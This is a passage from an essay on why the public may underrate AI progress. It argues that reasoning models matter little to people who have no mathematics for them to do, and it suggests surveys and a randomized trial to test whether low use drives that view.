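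More exposure probably wouldn't have changed many minds either. OpenAI's 2024 comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o suggested that people who mainly want advice or help with a letter may notice little difference in a reasoning model's answer, except that it takes longer. People can only be impressed by a model's mathematics if they have some for it to do and can tell whether the result is right. And if Wired is right about the router, the largest attempt so far to give free users reasoning made some of them use ChatGPT less.

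People who say that AI hasn't improved much may mean that it hasn't become much more useful to them, which can be true even if models now prove theorems. To show that low use causes the public to underrate AI, researchers would have to ask people what they think current models can do and compare the answers with what the models can do. A company would have to turn reasoning on for a random group of users for a month or two and then question both that group and the other users, because people who choose to press Think probably follow AI more closely anyway.
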